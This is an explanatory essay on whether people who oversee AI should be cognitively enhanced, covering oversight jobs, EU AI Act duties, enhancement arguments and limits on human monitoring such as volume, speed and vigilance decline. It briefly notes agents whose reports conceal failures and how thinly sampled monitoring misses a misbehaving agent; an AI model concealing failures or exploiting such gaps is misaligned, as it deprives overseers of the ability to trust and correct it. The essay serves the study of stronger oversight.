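# Should the people who oversee AI be cognitively enhanced, and who should get the enhancement?

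## What human overseers do and what enhancing them means

People who oversee artificial intelligence (AI) judge, monitor, correct or stop AI systems, or decide whether anyone may use them. Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a healthy person's mental performance above its usual level. AI systems now produce much work that their overseers cannot easily check, and some writers propose to address this by enhancing people with drugs, brain implants, genetic methods or AI tools. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), for instance, the blogger tsvibt expects amplifying human intelligence to make an existential catastrophe from AI less likely.

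Suppose a supplier offers an AI laboratory, or the agency that regulates it, a treatment that makes its forty safety reviewers better at reasoning. Whether the director should accept depends on what the reviewers do, because "overseer" covers at least four jobs and a different mental ability limits performance in each.

### Four jobs and the ability that limits each

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate effort to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Overseers monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, agreed criteria or the law call for it. They succeed if harms become rarer and less severe. They can achieve this by taking over when the system fails, by catching its errors, or, hardest of all, by working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. To intervene, they need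 both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to act on it, and enhancement can supply only the understanding.

Grading means scoring or ranking a model's outputs, usually so that its developer can train the model on the scores. A grader has to tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct, which takes subject knowledge and careful reasoning. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, gives the example of judges who cannot tell whether a program will run by reading it. Errors that graders share are especially harmful because the model learns them in training.

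Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025) asked 475 online participants to judge whether sentences from the company's Gemini model were accurate. Individual participants were right 75.1 percent of the time, and an AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7 percent of the time. Taking the participants' majority verdict on each sentence raised human accuracy to 80.6 percent, a gain of 5.5 points without cognitive enhancement. The researchers had not picked participants for skill at fact-checking, and trained graders might do better.

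Monitoring means watching a system while it runs and stepping in when something goes wrong. Increasingly, the system is an AI agent, a model that carries out a long chain of actions without a person directing each one. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the overseer must keep in mind the agent's goal, plan and past actions, and judge each approval request as an expert would. Working memory and sustained attention limit how well a person can do this. People who face one approval request after another stop reading them closely, which is called "approval fatigue". UK AISI describes a related problem for auditors, who struggle to stay attentive when failures are rare.

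Volume is a separate problem, and reading somewhat faster does little to solve it. If a group of agents produces ten times what a reviewer can read, reading 20 percent faster raises the share the reviewer sees from 10 percent to 12 percent.

Safety researchers work out how to test AI systems and how to correct them. Much of this work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. The scarce ability is original reasoning, which here means seeing which problem to work on when nobody knows the answer and a mistake may take months to show. AI has improved less at this than at coding. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Of the four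 jobs, safety research would probably benefit most from a large gain in human intelligence.

Somebody also has to decide whether to release a model, restrict it or shut it down. This requires weighing conflicting evidence and judging how much confidence it supports. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerns how far AI is speeding up research at one leading developer, shows how difficult this is. Much of the evidence that Anthropic later withheld from the public had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so a regulator who reads only the public version lacks facts that greater intelligence would not supply.

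Missing facts are one of several causes of failure outside the overseer's mind. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, lists the conditions for effective oversight: what overseers can know about the system, what they can change, whether they can hold their attention and act on what they see, and what motivates them. Gaube and colleagues add time, resources and clear responsibilities. In their hospital example, an AI tool flags suspected bleeding on head scans and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. If the hospital allows too little time to open the scans, a sharper radiologist will miss the same bleeds. So a proposal to enhance overseers fails, however well the treatment works, unless it can name the job, the failure, and the ability whose shortage causes that failure.

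### How AI outran unaided checking

Checking AI output used to be simpler. Mitchell and colleagues recount that older systems gave a single output, such as a prediction or a risk score, and the overseer's main task was to make sure it was correct. Language models write long texts and programs that often have no single right answer to compare them with. Agents add many intermediate steps, and their reports sometimes conceal failures. Professional testers also find the work harder. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

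The main response so far has been to help people judge work they could not judge unaided, mostly with AI assistance, without altering their brains. Methods of this kind are usually called scalable oversight. UK AISI describes the idea as reducing a hard question to easier ones that people can judge reliably. For example, a second model might criticise the answer, or two models might debate while a person judges. Jain and colleagues prefer the term "amplified oversight", because "scalable" can also refer to checking a very large number of outputs.

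Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an early trial in which participants answered exam questions, and questions about long passages under a time limit, while talking to an unreliable chatbot. They did substantially better than both the chatbot alone and people without it. The researchers knew the right answers because they had chosen tasks that human specialists could do. Nobody could check the answers of a system that outperforms every specialist in this way. Still, the result gives the director with forty reviewers a standard for judging a treatment, which has to help reviewers more than a good assistant does or add to the assistant's benefit.

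### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act lays down duties of human oversight for "high-risk" systems, a class that includes remote biometric identification. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, obliges providers, the companies that develop or sell such systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be in a position to:

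- understand what the system can and cannot do, and spot anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- halt the system safely, with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

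The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organisations that use the AI systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them.

Neither article mentions enhancement, so a deployer can't cite them to justify requiring it, but they don't forbid it either. If anything, Article 14 counts against enhancement, because it requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them. A provider whose product only enhanced people could oversee would have trouble arguing that it had met that requirement.

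These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets their start date as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* confirms both dates. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amending law also softened the requirement that providers and deployers ensure their staff are literate in AI. They must now take measures to support that literacy.

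The Act covers general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, in a separate chapter, so Articles 14 and 26 give laboratories little direct guidance on who should oversee an unreleased model.

### Changing the person or giving the person a tool

In *Cognitive Enhancement*, the philosophers Bostrom and Sandberg use the term broadly to mean anything that amplifies or extends the mind's core capacities by improving "internal or external information processing systems". This includes drugs, schools, notebooks and AI assistants. They say computing has produced the most dramatic gains so far.

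Many people would distinguish the drug from the assistant. A drug, an implant or a genetic change alters the person, who keeps the gain from one task to the next. An assistant doesn't alter the person, so the gain disappears when someone switches it off.

The line between enhancing overseers and giving them better tools or training is hard to hold. If a reviewer finds ten more faults, the system becomes safer by the same amount whether a pill or a program helped. A brain-computer interface, which reads signals from the brain or writes signals into it, is a tool inside a body. Tools also change their users. Mitchell and colleagues review evidence that long use of automation wears down the vigilance and critical thinking that oversight needs. Training alters the brain too, but nobody regards it as a medical matter.

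The distinction between AI tools and methods that change the person still matters in practice. An overseer can stop using an assistant at the end of a shift but cannot set aside an implant or an edited gene, so consent and bodily risk are far more important with these methods. With AI tools, the greater concern is dependence on the system or company being overseen. Unlike a stimulant, an assistant may share the blind spots of the system under review if the two have common training or design, and its supplier may be the company the overseer is supposed to check.

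### Modest gains, strong gains and how to read an effect size

Strong enhancement means a gain large enough to turn an average mind into an exceptional one. A common figure is 30 to 50 IQ points, which would take a person from the average score of 100 to between 130 and 150. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so about one person in 44 reaches 130 and about one in 2,300 reaches 150. No existing method produces a gain this large. Today's methods offer modest enhancement, often of something narrower than intelligence, such as alertness.

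The hope that enhanced researchers would solve the alignment problem depends on strong enhancement, but it is easy to argue for strong enhancement and then adopt a mild form. Being a little more alert may help someone watch agents through a night shift, but it will do much less for a researcher who needs a new idea.

Researchers usually report gains as effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between the average scores of the treated and untreated groups, divided by the standard deviation. Suppose 100 reviewers each search a program with 100 planted faults. Half the reviewers take a drug and half take a placebo. The placebo group finds 60 faults on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and the drug group finds 62. The effect size is (62 − 60) / 10 = 0.2, which is small by convention. A large effect, 0.8, would mean the drug group found 68 faults on average.

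If the effect is 0.2 standard deviations and scores follow a bell curve, about 58 percent of the treated reviewers score above the untreated average, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. An effect of 0.2 equals 3 IQ points, and 0.8 equals 12. Strong enhancement would be an effect of 2 to 3.3, or about 30 to 50 points.

An effect size depends on the spread of scores as much as on the gain. If the laboratory had hired only reviewers of similar skill, so that the standard deviation was 5, the same two extra faults would give an effect size of 0.4. An effect size also applies only to the test that produced it. A gain of 0.4 in recalling lists of words may not carry over to finding faults, and only a trial on the job can show whether it does.

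### The questions in order

The director now has a series of questions to ask the supplier and the laboratory. If a proposal fails an early question, nobody needs to answer the rest.

1. Which oversight job is the treatment for, and does a shortage of mental ability explain the failures there?
2. Would smarter people make AI safer on balance, or would the same treatment speed up the people who build the dangerous systems?
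3. How far do overseers fall short today on the work itself?
4. How much does the method improve healthy adults, at what risk, and will the gain come in time?
5. Would an AI assistant, better training or simply more reviewers do as much?
6. May an employer or a government ask overseers to accept the treatment, or require it of them?
7. If supplies are limited, who should have it first?
8. What would stop control over AI from gathering in the hands of the enhanced?

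## The argument for smarter overseers and the argument that it would backfire

People who want to make humans smarter because of AI have at least two plans. One is for strongly enhanced researchers to work out how to align AI while everyone else stops building more powerful systems. Another is for people to connect their brains to AI and keep pace with it as it improves. The plans need different technology and differ on whether AI development should continue, so evidence for one often doesn't support the other.

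### Solving alignment or keeping pace with AI

The best-known advocates of enhanced researchers are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say alignment looks solvable but is far beyond today's researchers, who can't reliably tell a real solution from one that merely convinces them. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann could tell the difference. The work would take many such people years or decades. Yudkowsky and Soares do not expect them to win a race against AI development, so they say AI companies have to stop first. They are unsure that enhancement will work and want humanity to explore other options too.

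To get researchers beyond Einstein, their plan would require strongly enhancing people who are already exceptional. A similar gain in ordinary people would only produce the kind of people AI laboratories can already hire.

Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink, has long favoured joining people to AI through a fast link between brain and computer, so that they can take part in what AI does instead of falling behind it. This plan doesn't require a halt to AI development, since the joined person can do more as the AI improves. But it assumes that the person will still have something to contribute. A faster link helps an overseer who is held back by reading and typing, but does little for one who can't tell whether the AI's plan is safe. It also leaves alignment unsolved, and joining a person to a misaligned system gives that system access to their brain.

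In an essay from the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats enhanced human labour as one milestone among several. In his view, safety depends on three abilities: developing AI safely at a given level of capability, judging how much risk a development carries, and holding back when the risk is too high. Safety researchers supply most of the first ability, graders and monitors supply much of the second, and the people who decide on releases supply the third. Better human thinking could improve all three, but so could a global pause, AI systems that do alignment research, or better ways to see what happens inside a model.

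Carlsmith understands MIRI's strategy as a global pause followed by enhanced human labour. He is more interested in automated alignment researchers. Enhanced people have the advantage of human motives, but nobody can copy a biological brain or run it at a hundred times its normal speed. An enhancement project therefore competes for money and time with automated researchers, which may do far more work but are harder to trust.

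### The case in five premises

Put together, the argument for enhanced researchers runs roughly as follows.

1. Nobody yet knows how to align an AI far more capable than people, and a failure may leave no second attempt.
2. Finding out how depends on foresight and theoretical insight more than on trial and error.
3. Strongly enhanced people would have more foresight and insight.
4. They would keep roughly human values, so other people could trust them with the work.
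5. They would finish before anyone builds such an AI.

If all five hold, enhancing researchers makes a catastrophe less likely.

On values, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans come "pre-aligned" because a modestly smarter person would have the same brain architecture and emotions as everyone else, and other people could still understand their reasons. A commenter on the forum post *New cause area: human intelligence amplification* (2026) replies that "unaligned" superintelligent humans might be more dangerous than AI, because tribalism and bias drive people too. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that fear of a power grab is reasonable, and they would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly and put them in a well-designed institution.

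Somebody would also have to check that the treatment had not changed the person's motives. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes a safeguard for computer emulations of human brains that could be adapted to people. A few members of a group receive the enhancement, and unenhanced colleagues examine them before anyone else receives it. But researchers can validate the tests only on minds within the existing range of ability, and must then use them on minds outside it. Small steps and long trials reduce this problem but slow the project. The premise about values is therefore safest for small gains, which are the least likely to solve alignment.

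Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that more intelligent researchers might have better foresight, because they might notice their own rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. They compare today's researchers to alchemists, who felt that they were learning to make gold and could not tell that they weren't. Their example of foresight is Einstein, who worked out general relativity from slight evidence, before satellite clocks could show its effects. Their suggestion is a conjecture about people who have never existed. Einstein was also chosen as an example because he turned out to be right, and physicists could test his theory afterwards without risking everyone's life.

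Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who blogs as tsvibt and works on human intelligence amplification, gives a better reason for putting foresight first. People trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as humans, can fail many times and learn from each failure, but nobody can learn from the first AGI if it is badly misaligned and kills everyone. Benson-Tilsen also believes that most of the important alignment problems will appear only in AGI, so researchers can learn little about them from experiments on weaker systems.

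In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) suggests making alignment less dependent on genius. Researchers could turn safety problems into concrete challenges and benchmarks, which would allow trial and error, or divide a hard problem into parts that moderately talented people could solve. If this works, a laboratory should hire more researchers and has less reason to enhance them. But this approach will fail if Benson-Tilsen is right about experiments, and rare intelligence will then be much more valuable.

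### The reversal test

Much of the general case for enhancement rests on a thought experiment in *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006). Bostrom and Ord suspect that opposition to raising human intelligence often comes from status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. One study they cite asked two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with reliable service and one with cheaper, less reliable service, to choose among combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred what they had and 5.7 percent chose the other group's service. For the customers with less reliable service, the figures were 58.3 and 5.8 percent.

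If someone thinks that raising a quantity, such as average intelligence, would do more harm than good, the test is to ask them whether lowering it would be better. If they say no, they must think the present value is a local optimum, better than the values on either side of it. Few values are local optima, so they need to explain why the present one is.

Sometimes there is a good reason to keep a trait as it is. Making everyone four inches taller, for example, would bring no obvious benefit and would require new clothes, vehicles and buildings. Bostrom and Ord consider whether evolution, the cost of change, the risk of the unknown, or an ethics that counts only people who will exist anyway could justify keeping intelligence where it is. They conclude that none of these justifies it.

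They add a second version, the double reversal test, to account for the disruption that change can cause. In it, a poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy would raise everyone's intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and everyone will become smarter than before unless somebody adds more. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison. If so, a smarter population must be acceptable, and enhancement would have produced the same outcome without the poison.

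Benson-Tilsen applies the simple version to AI. Making people less smart would not reduce the risk of catastrophe, and it is implausible that the present level of intelligence happens to be the safest, so making people smarter would probably reduce the risk.

The reversal test is weakest at its opening step. A less intelligent population would build AI more slowly, so someone who thinks slower development improves the odds can answer that lowering intelligence would reduce this particular risk. Notes for an online reading group on *Superintelligence* report that Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI, expected cognitive enhancement to be bad on balance, largely because of Yudkowsky's argument that economic growth increases AI risk. The notes take the opposite view, that growth reduces it. The reversal test can't settle this dispute, because the answer to its opening question depends on who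 is right.

The reversal test has other limits. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that it is less conclusive for very large changes, such as the one Yudkowsky and Soares want. *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* (Clarke, 2016) argues that opponents of enhancement can meet the burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they believe.

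The test is far more persuasive when only the overseers are enhanced. Hardly anybody thinks a laboratory would be safer if its forty safety reviewers reasoned slightly worse while its engineers stayed the same. So anyone who objects to making the reviewers reason slightly better has to name a specific harm, such as side effects or unfair pressure to take part.

### Speeding up the danger along with the cure

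Enhancing overseers becomes harder to defend once the people building AI are enhanced too. Bostrom imagines a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything. It would change nothing important, just as a film has the same ending at double speed. Enhancement therefore matters only if it speeds up some things more than others.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that at the present pace solving alignment will take 40 years and building dangerous AI will take 20. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, alignment takes 20 years and dangerous AI takes 10, so alignment still comes too late. In this example, alignment comes first only if enhancement speeds it up by more than twice as much as it speeds up AI development. If enhancement makes alignment work 3 times as fast and AI development 1.2 times as fast, alignment takes about 13 years and dangerous AI about 17.

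Bostrom gives two reasons to expect cognitive enhancement to help work on controlling AI more than work on building it. Progress on control may depend more on extreme intellectual ability, whereas builders can make up for less ability with experiments and time. More capable people may also be more likely to see why control deserves priority. He tentatively favours enhancement, but describes a case where it would fail. If the danger were a new weapon and humanity mainly needed decades of experience in avoiding war, faster thinking would only bring the weapon sooner.

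*HIA and X-risk part 2* has the most thorough list of ways enhancement could backfire. Benson-Tilsen, who supports enhancement, includes every reason he can think of. He believes some are false or overstated, but others make him hesitate. He assumes that enhancement would be open to everyone.

He expects enhancement to speed up speculative research on new kinds of AI more than most other work, because a shortage of difficult ideas holds it back. Such research also attracts people who like technical puzzles and working alone. Large training runs depend less on new ideas, but the companies behind them have the money and prestige to recruit enhanced people.

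Alignment research may benefit less than AI development from extra intelligence. AI developers can run many experiments side by side and combine the results. Alignment researchers often learn only that a whole class of solutions will not work, and each of them has to understand most of the earlier failures before starting. Benson-Tilsen therefore thinks alignment gains mainly from a few extremely smart people, while AI development also gains from many somewhat smarter ones. Today's methods offer modest gains, so a treatment available soon would probably help AI development more than alignment if everybody received it.

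Bostrom and Benson-Tilsen agree that alignment needs exceptional minds. They disagree about how much AI development would also gain from cognitive enhancement, and neither measures this.

Regulation might gain less from enhancement than either kind of research would. Legislators need time to understand a danger, negotiate and deal with lobbyists, and most current legislators would not be enhanced. If researchers speed up and regulators don't, the rules may eventually stop constraining anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer, in *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, that smarter people would also be better at the hard work of writing treaties, policies and professional rules. They add that rapid progress in medicine and science would remove much of the excuse for rushing to build superhuman AI. Both points are plausible, but parliaments made up mostly of unenhanced people would still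 have to approve a better treaty.

Society might also be less able to regulate enhanced people. Benson-Tilsen notes that others would find it harder to spot enhanced people's mistakes or lies, or to persuade them with arguments that work on ordinary people. If enhancement is controversial, those who choose it may be unusually willing to break norms. Companies or governments might hurry to finish powerful AI before enhanced people could stop them.

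He replies in the first part of the essay that smarter AI developers would more readily understand that they were building something lethal. A large group of obviously brilliant people all opposing AGI would also make it embarrassing for developers to continue. He concedes that very smart people can persuade themselves of false things. Money and status give AI developers a strong reason to do so, which a higher IQ would not remove.

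### Intelligence without wisdom

Some philosophers worry less about AI than about what clever people do with any powerful technology. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008 that it is much easier to do great harm than equally great good. Cognitive enhancement would speed up scientific progress, which lets ever smaller groups kill millions of people, for instance with nuclear or biological weapons. In a large population, a few people will want to do so. They conclude that humanity urgently needs moral enhancement, the use of biological methods to improve people's motives. Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes their view that the growth of knowledge would be "instrumentally bad for us on the whole".

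John Harris, in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, reads Persson and Savulescu as wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold until moral enhancement is perfect, universal and compulsory. He objects that moral enhancement must itself be largely cognitive. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, a review of the debate, reports his view that cognitive enhancement is the best defence against disaster. Harris also points out that incompetent people with powerful weapons are dangerous. Persson and Savulescu agree in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, but reply that they claimed only that moral improvement is necessary for removing the danger, not that it is sufficient.

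Others doubt that cognitive and moral enhancement could be done in sequence. Carter and Gordon argue in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that trying to make someone think better already involves aiming at certain moral goods. Gordon and Ragonese argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that delaying cognitive enhancement would also delay the science that moral enhancement needs.

The strength of this worry depends on how many people are enhanced. If one person in 100,000 would use extra intelligence for mass murder, enhancing ten million people would produce about 100 such killers. If only forty reviewers are enhanced, the chance of producing even one is about 1 in 2,500, and the laboratory can vet them first, although a reviewer with access to a dangerous model could do more harm than most people. With AI, unlike with a bomb, a well-meaning developer who has misunderstood the system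 could cause the catastrophe, and kinder motives alone would not prevent that. Harris's point about incompetence fits this case better than Persson and Savulescu's point about wickedness.

Benson-Tilsen lists a related worry, that enhancement would make people more capable without making them wiser. He compares this to giving a three-year-old the strength of an adult but not the self-control. Researchers can measure IQ fairly easily but have no comparable test of wisdom, so they would probably try to raise IQ. He answers that judgement and wisdom are also difficult mental tasks, and that people might do them better with more brainpower. That seems right for tracing the consequences of a decision, but it is less convincing for humility or patience, which he describes as less closely tied to IQ.

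A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* supports the worry by estimating that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, yet almost none of them work on AI risk, even though the subject is now widely known. The commenter infers that intelligence contributes little to good strategic judgment. The estimate is based on a worldwide average IQ of 100. Another commenter objects that the true average is lower, and later estimates in the thread range from one million to about seven million.

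The smaller figures don't refute the objection, but the inference is weaker than it looks, because the share of people working on AI risk could be low among the very intelligent and still rise with intelligence. If one in 10,000 very intelligent people worked on AI risk, compared with one in a million other people, intelligence would make a large difference even though very few people in either group did this work. Testing this would require comparing people at several levels of ability who had met the same arguments and had the same chance of a job in the field. A reply in the thread describes the question as a possible crux and suggests that the answer may be to improve other traits, and the culture around enhanced children, as well as intelligence.

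### How much time there is

Even if enhanced researchers are wise and keep their values, they have to solve alignment before dangerous AI arrives. Whether they can do so decides the case for strong enhancement, and delay makes it much harder. In the example with 40 years of alignment work and 20 years to dangerous AI, immediate enhancement has to speed up alignment by more than twice as much as AI development. If enhancement comes after 15 years, alignment has 25 years left and dangerous AI is 5 years away, so the ratio has to be more than 5. After 20 years, no ratio is enough. McAleese expects that if AI progress is fast, the first generation of enhanced researchers will not be ready before the first superintelligent AI, and genetic methods would not produce researchers until the enhanced children grew up.

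If AI development is halted, enhancement helps even if it speeds up alignment and AI development equally. In the same example, ordinary researchers would need a halt of 20 years. If enhanced people were available from the start and doubled the speed of both kinds of work, alignment would take 20 years and dangerous AI would take 10 once development resumed, so a 10-year halt would be enough. This is why Yudkowsky and Soares put the halt first, and why quoting them in support of enhancement without a halt misrepresents their plan.

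Waiting has risks of its own. McAleese guesses that each year of alignment research lowers the risk from superintelligent AI by about one percentage point, starting from 50 percent. Using estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, he puts the yearly risk of existential catastrophe from natural disasters, nuclear war and environmental damage at about 0.003 percent, roughly 300 times less. On those figures, a delay is well worth the added risk. New technologies such as engineered diseases weaken the case, since together they might carry an 8 percent risk this century, close to Ord's 10 percent for AI. McAleese stresses that his figures are very uncertain, but the gap between one percentage point and 0.003 is so wide that the comparison would hold even if they were far off.

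A more serious difficulty is that a halt may not stop the kind of research to which enhanced people would contribute most. Governments can find and close large data centres, but Benson-Tilsen points out that researchers can pursue new ideas about AI on ordinary computers and in conversation, which is hard to detect or even define. If many enhanced people are outside the alignment programme, some of them could bring dangerous AI closer during the halt. A proposal for strong enhancement therefore needs either a halt that covers this kind of research or good evidence that enhancement would advance alignment much more than it would advance dangerous AI.

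The director with forty reviewers has an easier case, because a modest treatment used only by the reviewers would do almost nothing to speed up AI development. But engineers in the same building may want it too, and the laboratory would have a commercial reason to agree. If the treatment helps reviewers read 20 percent faster but also helps engineers produce 20 percent more agent output, the reviewers will read no larger share of that output. The director should accept the treatment only if the reviewers' gain will exceed any increase in the work they have to check.

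## Measuring how far overseers fall short

Before the director can judge a treatment, someone has to find out why the forty reviewers miss faults now. Five limits on the reviewers' side explain most misses:

- **Volume:** the system produces more than the staff have hours to read.
- **Speed:** the system acts before a person can reach a verdict.
- **Attention:** the reviewer looks at the fault without taking it in.
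- **Knowledge:** the reviewer lacks a fact needed to recognise the fault.
- **Reasoning:** the reviewer has the time, the facts and a rested mind, and still can't work out that something is wrong.

A limit binds if relieving it would let reviewers catch many more faults. Enhancement helps only if it moves a limit that binds.

### A trial with planted faults

The director can look for what most limits reviewers by planting faults in ordinary work and using records to trace what happened to each one they missed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers catch 40 faults out of 100. Nobody opened the files containing 30 of the others, and reviewers opened the files containing 6 more only after the agent had acted. They read the remaining 24 faults in time but approved them. When rested colleagues look at those 24 at the start of a shift, they find 9. After a briefing on the software, they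 find 8 more. Nobody finds the last 7, even with a week to look.

In this laboratory, reviewers caught 40 of the 64 faults they read in time. A drug that abolished lapses of attention would help them catch at most 9 more, and a treatment that perfected their reasoning would help them catch at most 7 more. Reading every file in time would add about 22 catches, if reviewers caught the other 36 faults at the same rate. Perfect reasoning would then add about 11 catches instead of 7, so the director should repeat the trial whenever one of these limits changes.

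Overseers miss some faults by chance, and a second reader would find those under any conditions. A control group therefore has to reread the 24 faults in the middle of an ordinary shift, without a briefing. The laboratory can also plant only faults that somebody there understands. No control can correct for this, so the trial will underestimate the shortage of reasoning wherever the AI makes mistakes that nobody on the staff could explain.

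Difficult tests also take up experts' time. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' work. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a set of tasks for testing AI agents, includes 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Only 5 of them had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest.

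### Volume and speed

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), on the order of 10,000 agents worked at the same time, and they reached the proof about 88 hours after the first ones started. If all of them ran throughout, having a person watch each agent would take 880,000 hours, or 440 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. If every watcher were 10 percent faster, it would take 400 person-years, so a team of forty would finish in ten years instead of eleven.

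This calculation still understates how far overseers fall short, because agents write much faster than people read. The work used about 130 billion output tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. At three-quarters of a word per token, each agent wrote about 1,850 words a minute, while a careful reader reads perhaps 250. Reading everything would take roughly 3,250 person-years. Reading only the 2.7 million messages that the agents sent, at a minute each, would take more than 22 person-years.

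Cost is another measure of the gap. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of its GPT-6 Astra model. At that rate, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. If a watcher costs $100,000 a year, 440 person-years would cost $44 million, nearly seven times as much as the work itself.

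Instead of reading everything, reviewers could follow a random sample of agents. But if one agent in 10,000 misbehaves, forty people, each following a different agent, would together have only a 0.4 percent chance of watching the one that does. Working 10 percent faster would raise that to 0.44 percent. Software checked the finished proof in another 17 hours, but a correct proof doesn't establish that the agents behaved well while finding it.

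Reviewers can be too slow even when they have little to read. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A reviewer who needs two minutes to judge an action can't prevent one that takes effect in ten seconds, and thinking 20 percent faster would only cut the two minutes to 100 seconds. Making the agent wait for approval removes this limit, but it slows the work and gives tired reviewers more requests to read.

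### Attention and the price of careful checking

People become worse at spotting rare events the longer they watch for them, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth found that people watching for brief signals missed more of them after the first half hour. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* cites a study in which detection fell by 15 percent in 30 minutes on a monotonous task. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline usually appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, and starts sooner on harder tasks.

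*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, describes some simple remedies that Mackworth also found. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to concentrate had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes markedly reduced the decline and took up only about a tenth of the shift. Stimulants can slow it too, but their supplier should have to show that they work better than scheduled breaks.

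The best remedy depends on what declines. Suppose a fresh reviewer flags 80 percent of faulty items and wrongly flags 10 percent of sound ones. Two hours later the reviewer catches only 68 percent of the faults. If false alarms have also dropped, to 5 percent, the reviewer can tell faulty from sound as well as before but now demands stronger evidence before flagging anything. If false alarms are still at 10 percent, the reviewer has become worse at telling them apart. Signal detection theory separates the two cases with a measure of sensitivity, d′:

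d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve. The fresh reviewer's d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. In the case with fewer false alarms, d′ is about the same, at 0.47 + 1.64 = 2.11. In the other case it falls to 1.75.

Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether the vigilance decrement is a loss of sensitivity or a stricter standard for flagging. Many experiments produce so few false alarms that the rate can't fall further, which makes a stricter standard look like a loss of sensitivity. People may also stop looking for a while. Klein and Feltmate think that several causes operate together, in proportions that vary with the task. They cite an analysis of 30 studies in which watchers began by expecting too many signals, then flagged fewer as they learned how rare signals were. Planting more faults would address that more directly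 than a pill, since people flag more items when faults are more common.

Greater motivation and interest also made performance decline less over time in new experiments reported by Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) in *Advances in vigilance research*. This is hard to explain if performance declines only because the brain runs out of some resource. Most of this research used simple laboratory signals, such as a slightly brighter flash, so the same percentages may not apply to people reading an agent's records.

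Overseers also have less reason to be careful as AI improves. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon found that the pay needed to keep people checking carefully rises sharply as AI errors become rarer, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A reviewer who approves everything will nearly always be right, so careful work earns almost nothing extra. In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins describes an experiment in which recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly.

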